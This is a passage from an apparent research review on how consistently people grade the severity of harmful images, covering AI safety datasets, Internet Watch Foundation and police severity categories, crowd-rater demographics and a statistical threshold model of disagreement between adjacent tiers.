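Removing the severity tiers doesn't guarantee higher agreement. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) labelled 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or not applicable (too blurry or unclear to judge). About 45% were real-world images from the web, and the rest were AI-generated. Two of the researchers independently judged every image, and a third judged only those on which the first two disagreed.

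Raw agreement was 78% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.697. Kappa was slightly higher for the AI-generated images (0.710) than for the real-world ones (0.684). The overall kappa is hard to interpret exactly, because Fleiss' formula requires the same number of ratings for each image and the third researcher labelled only the disputed images. If chance agreement is estimated from the final share of each label, 78% raw agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.65.

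Both figures are lower than the 0.85 that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for violence on a four-tier scale. The studies differ in more than the number of tiers, so this comparison doesn't show that adding tiers makes people agree more. Qu and colleagues found their images by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the safe ones tended to resemble something unsafe. They also asked one question about 11 kinds of content, including deception, spam and politics, whereas Giakoumoglou's annotators considered one kind of harm at a time. A fair test would have the same people label the same images on both scales.

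### How the Internet Watch Foundation grades images

Some professionals grade images as part of their daily casework. In the United Kingdom, sentencing guidelines divide illegal images of child sexual abuse into categories A, B and C, with A the most severe. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, uses the same categories. It recorded 449,298 illegal images in 2025, according to its *Severity of Images*.

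The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes how a team of 14 assessors grades images. Each image gets one severity grade, based on the most severe thing it shows, so assessors don't have to decide how to combine several elements, which different people might do differently. They must still notice the most severe part, and one assessor says this takes close attention in collages, where one section is easy to miss.

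Once an assessor has graded an image, software creates a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file. Exact copies then get the same grade without further assessment, even if that grade is wrong. Changing a single pixel produces a new hash, so a slightly altered copy may come back for grading. Comparing the grades of these near-copies would be an easy way to measure how consistent the assessors are.

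The IWF has two main checks on its grades. A quality assurance team of five re-reviews samples of the assessors' work every day and reports to a different director. Outside experts also inspect the organisation every two years, as the IWF's *Audits and inspections* explains. Hedley, Gibbons and colleagues (2022) carried out one of these inspections over two days in November 2022. Their terms of reference included checking whether decisions about hashed images were consistent. The IWF's *Hotline audit*, which summarises the inspection, adds that they were also to sample the quality assurance team's work. It quotes their praise for the organisation's professionalism but gives no rate of agreement.

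These checks probably catch careless errors and misunderstandings of the guidelines. To measure reliability, though, a second assessor would have to grade a random sample without seeing the first grades, and the IWF would have to publish how often the two sets of grades matched.

Such a measurement would also help interpret trends. Category C made up 29% of the illegal images in 2024 and half of them in 2025. The IWF points out that the mix depends on which websites its analysts search, what the public reports and which police datasets it reviews. Those factors may well explain the whole change, but assessors could also have moved the line between B and C slightly. Regrading a fixed set of older images would test for such a shift, which the yearly shares alone can't rule out.

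The IWF changed the lower limit of its scale in October 2025, when it began to use an "exploitative" class for images that fall short of the legal threshold but still raise concern. In just over two months, assessors placed more than 72,000 images in this class, including some they had previously assessed as lawful. An image's label can therefore change even if the first assessor applied the old rules correctly. Like the mild tier in the study of generated images, the class combines severity with uncertainty. It covers content just below the threshold, images in which the person's age is hard to confirm, and lawful images of children who appear in illegal material elsewhere.

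### Agreement among police analysts

British police analysts agree closely when they assign legal severity categories to images already known to be illegal. For *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) recruited five analysts from one force's digital forensics unit, all with at least three and a half years in the job. The head of the unit selected 100 files, covering a range of severity, from closed cases that had ended in convictions. The analysts graded the files independently.

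Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for the 99 files with complete data. The analysts used the three categories about equally often, so this means two analysts gave a file the same grade about 94% of the time. Kappa was 0.94 for Category A, 0.91 for C and 0.86 for B, which was probably lowest because it is the only category with a neighbour on both sides. The disagreements were between adjacent categories in all but one file, where four analysts chose A and the fifth chose C. The researchers attributed this to a probable coding error.

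This is the strongest agreement on severity in any of these studies. It was helped by the legal categories, which depend mainly on what kind of activity is visible, so analysts don't have to judge how harmful an image is overall. It also helped that all five worked in the same unit. It is less clear that the categories measure harm well. The IWF assessor who describes grading collages also says that Category A material isn't always what affects assessors most.

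Every file came from a case that had led to a conviction, so the analysts sorted illegal images into three groups and hardly had to decide whether an image was illegal at all. The kappa of 0.91 therefore doesn't measure agreement on the lower limit of Category C, which the analysts described in interviews as open to interpretation.

They agreed much less when estimating age for the same files. The intraclass correlation was 0.63 when the estimates had to match in absolute terms and 0.73 when they only had to rise and fall together. The first figure is lower because some analysts consistently guessed higher than others, with the highest and lowest average estimates 3.6 years apart. For a typical file, the highest and lowest estimates were four to five years apart. Age can determine whether an image is illegal, though it doesn't affect whether the image belongs in A, B or C.

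An earlier study, *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017), did test the legal threshold. One researcher and four police employees judged whether images showed a child and whether they were indecent in the legal sense. Each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common and agreed on 87% to 95% of them. Those percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with the 0.91, and they don't measure agreement on severity tiers.

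Agreement can also look higher when reviewers see each other's decisions. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) tested this with reviewers from the Dutch National Police, who sort files into three unordered legal categories. Two reviewers first classified 1,000 images and videos without seeing earlier votes, then another 1,031 with earlier votes visible.

| Files | Kappa, earlier votes hidden | Kappa, earlier votes visible |
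|---|---|---|
| All | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

Raw agreement rose from 89.4% to 97.1%. The two rounds used different files, and the reviewers had more practice by the second, so the visible votes may not account for the whole increase. Still, Rottier and colleagues warn that reviewers may have followed earlier votes. If they did, the higher kappa reflects the influence of those votes as well as shared judgement. The same problem would affect any quality check where the second reviewer can see the first one's grade.

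The kappa of 0.670 for hidden votes is far below the British study's 0.91, but much of the gap comes from differences in the files and categories. The Dutch reviewers had to separate illegal files from lawful ones, which the British analysts hardly did. One category also dominated the Dutch labels, so the agreement expected by chance was about 68%, against about 34% in the British study. Raw agreement differed much less, at 89% in the Dutch study and roughly 94% in the British one.

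Rottier and colleagues then went through 49 of the disputed files with the two reviewers. The most common explanation was that only one of them had recognised the image as part of a known series. Under Dutch law, an image that looks neutral on its own can count as illegal if it belongs to a series containing explicit abuse. Both reviewers could therefore apply the policy correctly and still disagree, because one knew something that wasn't visible in the picture. A tool that showed reviewers the whole series might fix this, which more training in the policy wouldn't do.

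Many organisations require several people to agree before an image enters a database of illegal material. In the Dutch experiment, at least one of the three votes differed for 8.4% of files, even when reviewers could see the earlier votes. Rottier and colleagues also compared five organisations that maintain such databases. Two require three matching votes. Another went from three votes to two after an internal evaluation found that the third added little, and its staff now see less of the material. Where matching votes are required, disputed files stay out of the database until enough reviewers agree, so the finished labels look unanimous even if reviewers often disagreed.

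### Agreement beyond the team

Two teams can each be highly consistent and still label the same image differently. Experts interviewed by Rottier and colleagues said the legal threshold varies between countries, so reviewers have to judge each image against their own national law. One of the five organisations lists only images that meet a much narrower definition than the others use. Its reviewers might unanimously leave out an image that another organisation's reviewers unanimously include.

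Dataset teams can differ in the same way, though their policies are harder to compare than laws. Palaskar and colleagues recruited annotators from the United States and the European Union but collected no further demographic information, because they expected strict quality control to minimise individual bias. Certification and performance scores push annotators towards the same reading of the policy, but researchers can't use them to tell whether other companies would share that reading. Without background information, researchers also can't check whether, for example, younger and older annotators applied different thresholds.

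None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to give two separately trained teams the same images and compare agreement within each team with agreement between them.

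## Crowd studies with many raters per image

Members of the public disagree about harm much more than trained teams do, at least in DIVE, where about 32 people graded each AI-generated image together with its prompt.

### How DIVE selected its pairs and raters

The 1,000 pairs come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people searched for harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. The person who submitted a pair had marked it unsafe, and five policy raters then voted on it, so each pair had six votes. Rastogi and colleagues chose evenly split pairs first and unanimously unsafe ones last, within quotas for each combination of harm and topic. The final set has 450 pairs for bias, 300 for sexually explicit content and 250 for violence.

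| Unsafe votes out of six | Share of original collection | Share of DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the submitter only) | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 44.2% | 5.5% |

This selection removed most of the clearly unsafe pairs, which probably lowered agreement among the crowd. But DIVE also included 366 pairs on which the policy raters hadn't split. No policy rater had voted these unsafe, and only the submitter had objected.

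The 637 crowd raters belong to 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each group rated nearly every pair, usually once. All the raters had opted in to studies with harmful content, which probably excluded the people the images would upset most. The ethnic categories are broad. For example, "East Asian" includes people who identify as Middle Eastern, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians.

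### What a reliability of 0.24 means

The overall reliability of the ratings was 0.24. Rastogi and colleagues cite Krippendorff for this figure but don't state how they measured the distance between two grades. Their analysis of groups uses a method from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), which calculates Krippendorff's alpha by counting every mismatch equally. The 0.24 is therefore probably an alpha that ignores the order of the grades, and a version that treated close grades as partial agreement would probably be higher. The ratings are public, so anyone could calculate that version.

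The instructions also encouraged disagreement by asking raters to refer to their "unique values" and personal experiences, so the low figure doesn't show that they applied a rule badly.

Even so, an average of many ratings can be reliable. If 0.24 is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.61 for the average of five ratings:

5 × 0.24 / (1 + 4 × 0.24) = 0.61

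For 25 ratings, it predicts 0.89. These values are only illustrative, because the formula is meant for an intraclass correlation, and the alpha for unordered labels used here is probably too low.

A reliability of 0.89 would mean that a second panel of 25 with the same mix of people would rank the pairs in much the same way, but different groups could still disagree. When asked how harmful they themselves found a pair, Black raters gave an average of 1.20 on the scale from 0 to 4 over the whole dataset, and White raters gave 0.77. Suppose a single pair had the same averages, and ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1.2. With five raters from each group, each average would have a standard error of 0.54, so the gap of 0.43 would be hard to detect. With 100 from each, the standard error would be 0.12, and the gap would be much easier to detect.

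More ratings make each group's average more precise, but they don't bring the two averages closer together. A mixed panel's average would fall between them, at about 0.99 if half the raters were Black and half White, and about 0.86 if four in five were White.

### Differences between groups

Ethnicity made the largest difference to the average scores, and age made almost none:

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
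|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Gen Z (18–27) | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Millennial (28–43) | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Gen X (44 and over) | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Rastogi and colleagues express the differences as probabilities, with 0.5 meaning no difference. A randomly chosen woman's rating would be higher than a randomly chosen man's with probability 0.55, counting a tie as half, if both were from the same age band and ethnicity and judged the same topic. The probability that a Black rater would score higher than a White rater was 0.57. When the question was about harm to others, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

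These effects are small, though all are statistically significant. The difference between Gen Z and Gen X raters is also significant, even though its probability of 0.503 is barely different from chance (0.5). With almost 32,000 ratings, even a trivial difference can pass a significance test.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed DIVE with a statistical model that separates how strict each rater is from how harmful each pair is. Age, gender and ethnicity together explained 8.9% of the variation in strictness between raters. Demographic group therefore helps predict a person's ratings, but people within a group still differ a great deal.

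The group association index measures whether the members of a group share a view that outsiders don't. Prabhakaran and colleagues define it as

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

The numerator of the index is an ordinary alpha among the group's members. The denominator is calculated the same way but only compares members with outsiders. An index of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than they agree with outsiders. To check whether a high value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic labels many times and see how often a random group scores as high.

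| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Gen Z | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, millennial | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black, all ages | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| White, all ages | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| Women, all | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Latino, Gen X | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Of all the groups that Rastogi and colleagues tested, only the top three in this table had an index that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Young Black raters had an index of 1.38, but agreement within the group was only 0.33, so two of them would still often give the same pair different scores. Older Latino raters agreed with one another less than with raters outside the group, so that category doesn't seem to represent a common view.

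To see how often group differences would change a label, Rastogi and colleagues simulated two five-rater panels at a time, one drawn from a single group and the other from everyone else. They averaged each panel's scores, repeated the draw 100 times, and counted the pairs that one panel marked unsafe and the other safe in at least half the runs. Black, South Asian and Latino panels each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs that the comparison panels marked safe. This is about 6% of the 450 bias pairs, in a dataset chosen for disagreement.

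The crowd differed more from the policy raters. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) report in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* that most policy raters judged 25% of the pairs safe, while the crowd judged them unsafe. The mismatch was greatest for bias, which two automated classifiers also tended to miss. However, the crowd often saw no harm in pairs that policy raters had called violent.

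The 25% can't be generalised to other collections. About 53% of the pairs in Adversarial Nibbler had a majority of unsafe votes from policy raters, but only 24% of those selected for DIVE did. The selection therefore left far more "safe" verdicts for the crowd to contradict. It is also unclear whether the policy raters differed from the crowd because of their training or their demographics, since the researchers had no demographic information about them.

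### What the raters were reacting to

Wang and colleagues, in *Just a Strange Pic*, analysed the 5,372 comments that DIVE's raters left to explain their scores. The comments don't represent all raters equally. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 raters wrote more than 20 each, which makes up at least 35% of the total.

Some raters graded things that a safety team would not normally count as harm. They described distorted faces as disturbing, although the instructions didn't mention image quality, and one read a distorted face as a sign of pain. Others judged both the prompt and the image, writing for example that the prompt was racist but the picture was not. Two people can therefore give the same prompt-image pair different scores because they graded different parts of it.

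One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Twenty-eight raters marked the result as violent and four as not harmful. In several comments, raters explained that it looked like blood but the prompt had asked for paint. Someone who saw only the image would have no reason to think of paint, so seeing the prompt could plausibly lower the grade.

Raters also had to combine different harms into one score. A picture of a secretary sitting on a table received 19 labels for sexual content and 18 for stereotyping. Wang and colleagues found that nudity tended to outweigh other concerns, perhaps because it is easier to recognise than a stereotype. The IWF avoids this problem by grading only the most severe harm an image shows, but that works less well when raters disagree about which harm that is.

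The researchers also used GPT-4o to tag moral concerns in the comments. Pairs whose comments mentioned purity, a concern related to disgust, had higher harm scores and lower agreement. This result is tentative because the tags were inaccurate. On a test set of Reddit posts, the model found only 20% of the posts that people had labelled as about purity, and only 31% of the posts it tagged as about purity had that label.

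Much of the harm raters reported was harm they expected other people to feel. About 79% of raters gave a higher average score for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and for 24% the difference was more than half a point. Another 11% scored harm to themselves higher on average, and the rest had equal averages.

A dataset's severity grades will thus depend on which question raters are asked, and agreement may too. Wang and colleagues report quality scores of 0.66 for harm to others and 0.57 for harm to self, where higher values mean more agreement, although their text describes the self ratings as more consistent. Guesses about others may be more uniform because raters can draw on common ideas of what offends people. But the question did not specify who the others were, so some raters may have pictured the general public and some the group in the image.

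### Whether higher scores track more severe harm

Low agreement doesn't show whether an individual rater uses the scale sensibly. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested raters' "responsiveness to severity", meaning whether they give higher scores to more severe harm. Nobody can observe true severity directly, so the researchers used a reference that marks each item as safe or unsafe. They built one version from the policy raters' votes and another from the rest of the crowd's scores, split into safe and unsafe at each possible cut-off.

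Their first measure looks at every score in turn. Of the items that received a 2, for example, what share does the reference mark as unsafe? The share should rise with every step. Suppose two raters have these results:

| Score given | Rater A: share unsafe | Rater B: share unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% |

Both raters use the ends of the scale well, but rater B's scores of 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same thing. The measure, called monotonic precision area, compares every score with each lower score. For each pair, it takes how far the share at the higher score exceeds the highest share at or below the lower one. It adds up these differences and divides by the largest possible total. Rater A gets 0.67 and rater B gets 0.53. Ordinary correlations are less sensitive to such flat stretches in the middle of a scale,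 where adjacent tiers are hardest to separate.

The second measure, weighted recall area, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A rater can do well on this measure while using the middle scores almost at random.

Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to the images in DIVE and to a separate collection of 107,620 text comments. On DIVE, the results depended on whose ratings served as the reference. With policy raters as the reference, the Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision, though they separated safe from unsafe pairs about as well as other groups did. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, the Black groups scored lowest on both measures.

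A low score can therefore mean that a group ranks harms differently from the reference, not that its members were careless. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude such groups. It is also difficult to check a severity scale with safe/unsafe votes because, as with the SafeAtlas-VL levels, a rising share of unsafe votes shows that a breach is more likely, but not that it is worse.

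### Close agreement under one community's rules

People can agree closely about harm to a particular community when they have specific rules. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) studied AI-generated images of blind people and people with dwarfism. Disability experts identified six kinds of harmful depiction for each community, and two advocacy organisations helped refine the guidelines. For example, the rules for images of blind people forbid showing blindfolds outside sport or a guide cane being used to stir a cooking pot.

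Experts labelled 1,200 images for each community as safe or unsafe, with no severity tiers. Three of them labelled the same 100 images per community to test agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.65 for images of blind people and 0.97 for images of people with dwarfism.

Agreement on the individual rules varied much more:

| Rule | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No person with dwarfism in the image | 96% | 0.91 |
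| Adult with dwarfism shown as a child | 97% | 0.22 |
| Blindfold or other inappropriate eye covering | 96% | 0.80 |
| Distorted human body (images of blind people) | 88% | 0.41 |

The 0.97 mostly reflects whether experts could see a person with dwarfism in the image when the prompt asked for one. The rule about adults who look like children takes more judgement, and its kappa was only 0.22, partly because few images in the sample broke the rule. Still, when one expert marked a violation of this rule, another marked it only about 22% of the time. Experts can also agree that an image is unsafe but cite different rules, which would explain why agreement on the overall label for dwarfism was higher than on its main rule.

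These results can't be compared directly with DIVE's 0.24. Xu and colleagues used two labels instead of five scores, and their raters were researchers who had long worked with the communities. Community members didn't label the images, because the researchers wanted to protect them from offensive material. High agreement therefore shows that these raters could apply the guidelines consistently, not that blind people or people with dwarfism would all give the same labels.

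### Disagreement as error or as information

Mishra and colleagues distinguish labels based on a set of guidelines from labels that record what people perceive. Much of the dispute about disagreement is over which kind a severity label should be.

Moderation teams have good reasons to treat disagreement as error. An image should get the same treatment whoever reviews it, and people whose pictures are removed should be able to find out which rule they broke. Once a policy defines "moderate", a grade that departs from the definition is a mistake, even if the rater sincerely believes it. The comments in DIVE partly support this view. If a rater adds a point because a generator drew a face badly, most users of the label would want that point removed.

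But a team that labels consistently will also consistently miss any harm that its policy leaves out. Standard safety detectors had passed all the images that Xu and colleagues collected, yet the experts found violations in 32% of the images of blind people and 38% of those of people with dwarfism. Wang and colleagues want evaluations to make more room for personal judgement, but they accept that policies serve essential regulatory purposes. They propose keeping the policy and using raters' comments to find where it falls short.

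An image in DIVE whose prompt involved a racial slur is the best example of why disagreement should be treated as information. Every Black rater called it safe and every other rater called it unsafe. A majority vote would label the image "unsafe" and hide the fact that raters from the group the slur targets saw no harm. Majority votes can also hide harm when only a minority recognises an insult.

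Saakyan and colleagues tried to count such cases by sorting raters by their countries' position on a map of cultural values and looking for items that exactly one of four cultural quadrants would probably consider unsafe. They found 123 among the 887 DIVE pairs they could test, or 13.9%. This count is generous because any score above 0 counted as unsafe and a quadrant needed only three raters. If two of the three gave a 1, the method would estimate a 69% probability that most of their quadrant considers the item unsafe, which can be enough to flag it. With a stricter threshold, the rate across all the datasets they studied fell from roughly 10% to about 3%. Reassigning raters to quadrants at random would show how many of the 123 cases could arise by chance.

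Most of the disagreement in DIVE doesn't follow group lines. Demographics explain less than a tenth of the variation in raters' strictness, and even the most cohesive group has an alpha of only 0.33. Group differences also don't always relate to who appears in the image. The gap between harm to self and harm to others was 0.155 points smaller for women than for men, and still 0.140 points smaller with the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs removed. This suggests that women weren't reacting mainly to depictions of women. Rastogi and colleagues add that some raters, particularly White women, often justified their scores by the effect on other people, which may overstate the actual harm.

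The remaining disagreement isn't necessarily noise, since two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can have different values or experiences. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did. DIVE can't separate such stable differences from wavering or carelessness, because no one rated the same pair twice.

The two views are easier to reconcile if a team decides whose harm a label should record before anyone starts rating. Xu and colleagues did this by writing separate rules for each community. Under those rules, an expert who overlooks a blindfold has made an error, even though a general policy might not mention blindfolds. When a label is meant to record what the public thinks, raters have no such rule to break, and it would be better to publish the spread of ratings than only the most common score. In DIVE,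 about 15 of the 32 raters chose that score on an average pair.

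## Why raters split between adjacent tiers such as minor and moderate

When people disagree about severity, they usually differ by only one tier. The British police analysts were more than one category apart on just one of 99 files. Most disagreements were also one step wide in a study by Ford and colleagues, whose annotators graded AI replies rather than images. The most common disagreement was between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", which was bound to happen often because two-thirds of all the grades were "not at all harmful". But disagreements became steadily rarer as the gap widened, and annotators almost never chose opposite ends of the scale for the same reply.

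### The threshold model

A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose every image has an underlying severity somewhere on a line from harmless to extreme. A rater perceives that severity with some error, perhaps because she misses a detail or is in a different mood from yesterday. She grades the image moderate if the severity she perceives is above her personal threshold, and minor otherwise.

If *s* is the image's severity, *t* is her threshold and her errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, she chooses "moderate" with probability

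p = Φ((s − t) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Two raters with the same threshold and independent errors disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

For an image exactly on the threshold, p is 0.5 and the raters disagree half the time. One standard deviation above the threshold, p is 0.84 and they disagree 27% of the time. At two standard deviations, they disagree 4% of the time. The disagreement rates are the same below the threshold. Because these raters have identical standards, a split between them is mainly evidence that the image lies near the threshold.

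Raters are especially likely to split over images in middle tiers because these tiers have a threshold on each side. If the minor tier is four standard deviations wide, two raters will disagree about an image in its exact centre 9% of the time, but if it is only two standard deviations wide, that rises to 48%. Splitting a scale into more tiers makes each one narrower, so it tends to increase this kind of disagreement.

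Now suppose the stricter rater's threshold for moderate is at −1 on the severity line and the more lenient rater's is at +1. The table compares them with two raters who share a threshold at 0. It also shows what happens if both raters take more care and halve their errors.

| Severity of the image | Same threshold | Same threshold, errors halved | Different thresholds | Different thresholds, errors halved |
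|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% | 96% |
| 1 | 27% | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | under 1% | 16% | 2% |

When two raters take more care, they disagree more often about an image midway between their thresholds (96% of the time, up from 73%), because each applies her own standard more consistently and the standards conflict. If they made no errors, they would disagree about every image between their thresholds and agree about all the others.

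The effect on a whole dataset depends on where its images lie. If they are spread evenly along the line, halving the errors halves the disagreements between raters with the same threshold, but removes only about 5% of those between the two raters with different thresholds. A team that responds to every disagreement by asking raters to concentrate could therefore see little improvement.

The direction of the disagreements helps to distinguish raters who use different thresholds from raters who share one but apply it with some error. If two raters share a threshold, each gives the higher grade in about half of the splits. If their thresholds are two standard deviations apart and the images are evenly spread, the stricter rater gives the higher grade in about 98% of them. In the invented table of 100 images used earlier to explain kappa, the raters split between minor and moderate on 13 images,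 seven one way and six the other, which looks like error around a shared threshold. Researchers can check this without asking anyone to grade an image twice.

### What tier definitions leave open

Written definitions are meant to give all raters the same thresholds. BeaverTails-V defines each tier separately for 20 kinds of harm, so it can be used to check how well this works. The table paraphrases the definitions for two of these harms, one involving visible acts and the other something much vaguer.

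| Tier | Violence and physical harm | Psychological harm and manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | nothing violent or harmful | no manipulation or psychological harm |
| Minor | minor aggression, such as raised fists without contact or an angry crowd | sad or frustrated expressions without harmful intent |
| Moderate | moderate violence, such as a scuffle or shoving | possible manipulation, such as signs of isolation or fear |
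| Severe | severe violence, such as visible injuries, assault or graphic harm | self-harm, suicide, or manipulation likely to cause distress |

Raters have to infer the line between minor and moderate violence mostly from the examples, because the definition "moderate violence" only repeats the name of the tier. The examples of raised fists and shoving suggest that physical contact separates the two tiers, and a rater can apply that rule consistently to most fights. But the rule would rate an image of a man pointing a gun at a shopkeeper as minor because it shows no contact, and few people would call that less violent than a shove.

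Contact no longer helps raters at the boundary between moderate and severe, where the examples are injuries and assault. A scuffle that gives somebody a bloody nose fits both tiers. A hard shove might too, because the definitions don't explain how assault differs from shoving. A child's grazed knee is a visible injury, though nobody has attacked the child. It is also unclear how to grade a boxing match, which involves a lot of contact and often some blood.

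The Internet Watch Foundation grades an image by the most severe thing in it. That rule would resolve the disagreement over the bloody nose but not the one over the shove, where raters disagree about how serious a single act is.

The definitions for psychological harm are harder to apply. Given a photograph of a woman crying alone by a window, one rater could reasonably choose minor because of her expression, another moderate because of her isolation, and a third safe because nothing in the picture shows that anyone has manipulated or harmed her. The definition of minor requires a lack of "harmful intent" but doesn't specify whether that means the intent of the woman, the photographer, or the person who posted the picture. The definition of severe is also unclear about whether the distress is the victim's or the viewer's.

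Intent appears in the definition of minor for five of the 20 kinds of harm, but never in the definition of moderate. For example, playful insults between friends are minor, while derogatory memes aimed at individuals are moderate. A photograph of a rude sign taped to somebody's back doesn't show whether his friends put it there as a joke. Raters have to guess, and they may guess differently even if they see the same things in the picture.

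Some of the other tier definitions also overlap. Under environmental damage, litter in a nature scene is minor and litter near a waterway is moderate, so a bottle on a forest riverbank could be either. The definition of moderate even includes the phrase "minor pollution" to describe what belongs in that tier.

The tiers also aren't comparable between categories. An identifiable face in a public place can make a photograph moderate for privacy, although ordinary holiday pictures often include one, while a photograph of an angry crowd is only minor for violence. A rater's choice of category can therefore change the grade, as it did for the two raters who disagreed about the crowd photograph at the start.

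The dataset's list of harms includes pornography and sexual crimes, but neither has published tier definitions. Ji and colleagues also don't report how often their annotators agreed on the tiers. The wording is good reason to expect disagreement, but we can't tell from it how much there was, and the annotators may have settled many of these cases among themselves in ways not recorded in the guidelines.

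### Four meanings of a middle tier

Even a carefully worded middle tier can confuse people if they have different ideas of what it is for. Datasets use their middle tiers in at least four ways.

A lower tier most naturally means less harm. On the scale that Ford and colleagues used for AI replies, "moderately harmful" means noticeable but manageable harm, and "very harmful" means significant harm with lasting consequences. Estimating the damage is difficult, but the tiers differ in only one respect.

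A middle tier can also mean that the image is less explicit. In the BeaverTails-V category for financial and academic fraud, an out-of-focus exam paper is minor and clearly visible cheating is moderate. The student might be cheating in the same way in both pictures. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study of generated images, the "mild" tier similarly covers images whose link to a harm takes some interpretation.

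In VLSU, "borderline" marks a benign context, such as an educational one, rather than a smaller amount of harm.

Finally, the middle can express doubt about whether there is any harm. This is roughly how SafeAtlas-VL uses its five levels for requests and replies, which depend on how three automated judges voted. Wang and colleagues checked the levels against existing safe/unsafe labels from two other datasets:

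| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Replies labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

An item in the middle level is about as likely to be unsafe as safe, which doesn't make it moderately harmful.

Some of the disagreement also arises because one of the three judges reads only text, so it grades a question about a photograph without seeing the photograph. If somebody sends a picture of a pipe bomb and asks how to make "one of these", that judge has no way to know what "these" are, and the request could end up in a disputed level for that reason alone.

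SafeAtlas-VL uses the same five level names for requests, replies and images, but only the levels for requests and replies describe a pattern of votes. For images, two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, each assigned a level directly, and Wang and colleagues dropped every image on which the two disagreed. A third model repaired badly formatted answers. An image labelled "safe-leaning disputed" is therefore one to which both models gave that label.

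These meanings can lead raters to grade the same image differently. Suppose a blurred news photograph shows a man lying in the road, possibly dead. A rater who thinks about the amount of harm may choose severe, because death is about as bad as harm gets. One who thinks about explicitness may choose minor, because the picture shows so little. Two others might both choose a middle tier for different reasons, one because the picture is news and the other because the man could just be drunk.

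The threshold model assumes that all raters place images on the same scale, so it doesn't work well when raters mean different things by severity. Those raters may put the same images in a different order, and their labels can differ by more than one tier. There may also be no consistently stricter rater. Someone who grades by explicitness will be more lenient about blurred corpses and stricter about graphic pictures of minor surgery.

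### What happens close to a boundary

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test of whether people order SafeAtlas-VL items by risk the same way the five levels do. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs, choosing the riskier item or calling the two equally risky. Across all three annotators, a third of the pairs came from the same level, a third from adjacent levels, and a third from levels at least two steps apart.

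| Distance between the levels | Higher-level item judged riskier | Judged equal | Lower-level item judged riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

When both items in a pair came from the same level, annotators judged their risk equal 67.6% of the time. In nearly a third of these comparisons, they saw a difference in risk that the levels don't reflect.

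An annotator can decide that one picture is worse than another without deciding whether either is moderate. Different personal thresholds between tiers therefore can't explain why people matched the expected order in only 61.8% of adjacent pairs. Some of the difficulty must come from judging the items or from the levels themselves.

The result also gives a rough idea of how close together the levels are. If each tie counts as half a choice for either item, people chose the higher-level item in 73% of adjacent pairs. If they perceive each item with a normally distributed error, this implies that the items are about 0.9 standard deviations of that error apart. A tier that narrow would produce a lot of disagreement even among raters with identical thresholds. But the true distance could be larger, because the 73% would also be lowered by incorrect labels and by the many levels that measure doubt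 when the annotators were judging risk.

The test is also limited because it combines images, requests and replies, with no separate result for images. Each annotator appears to have been given a different set of 500 pairs, so the percentages measure how well people agreed with the levels, not with one another.

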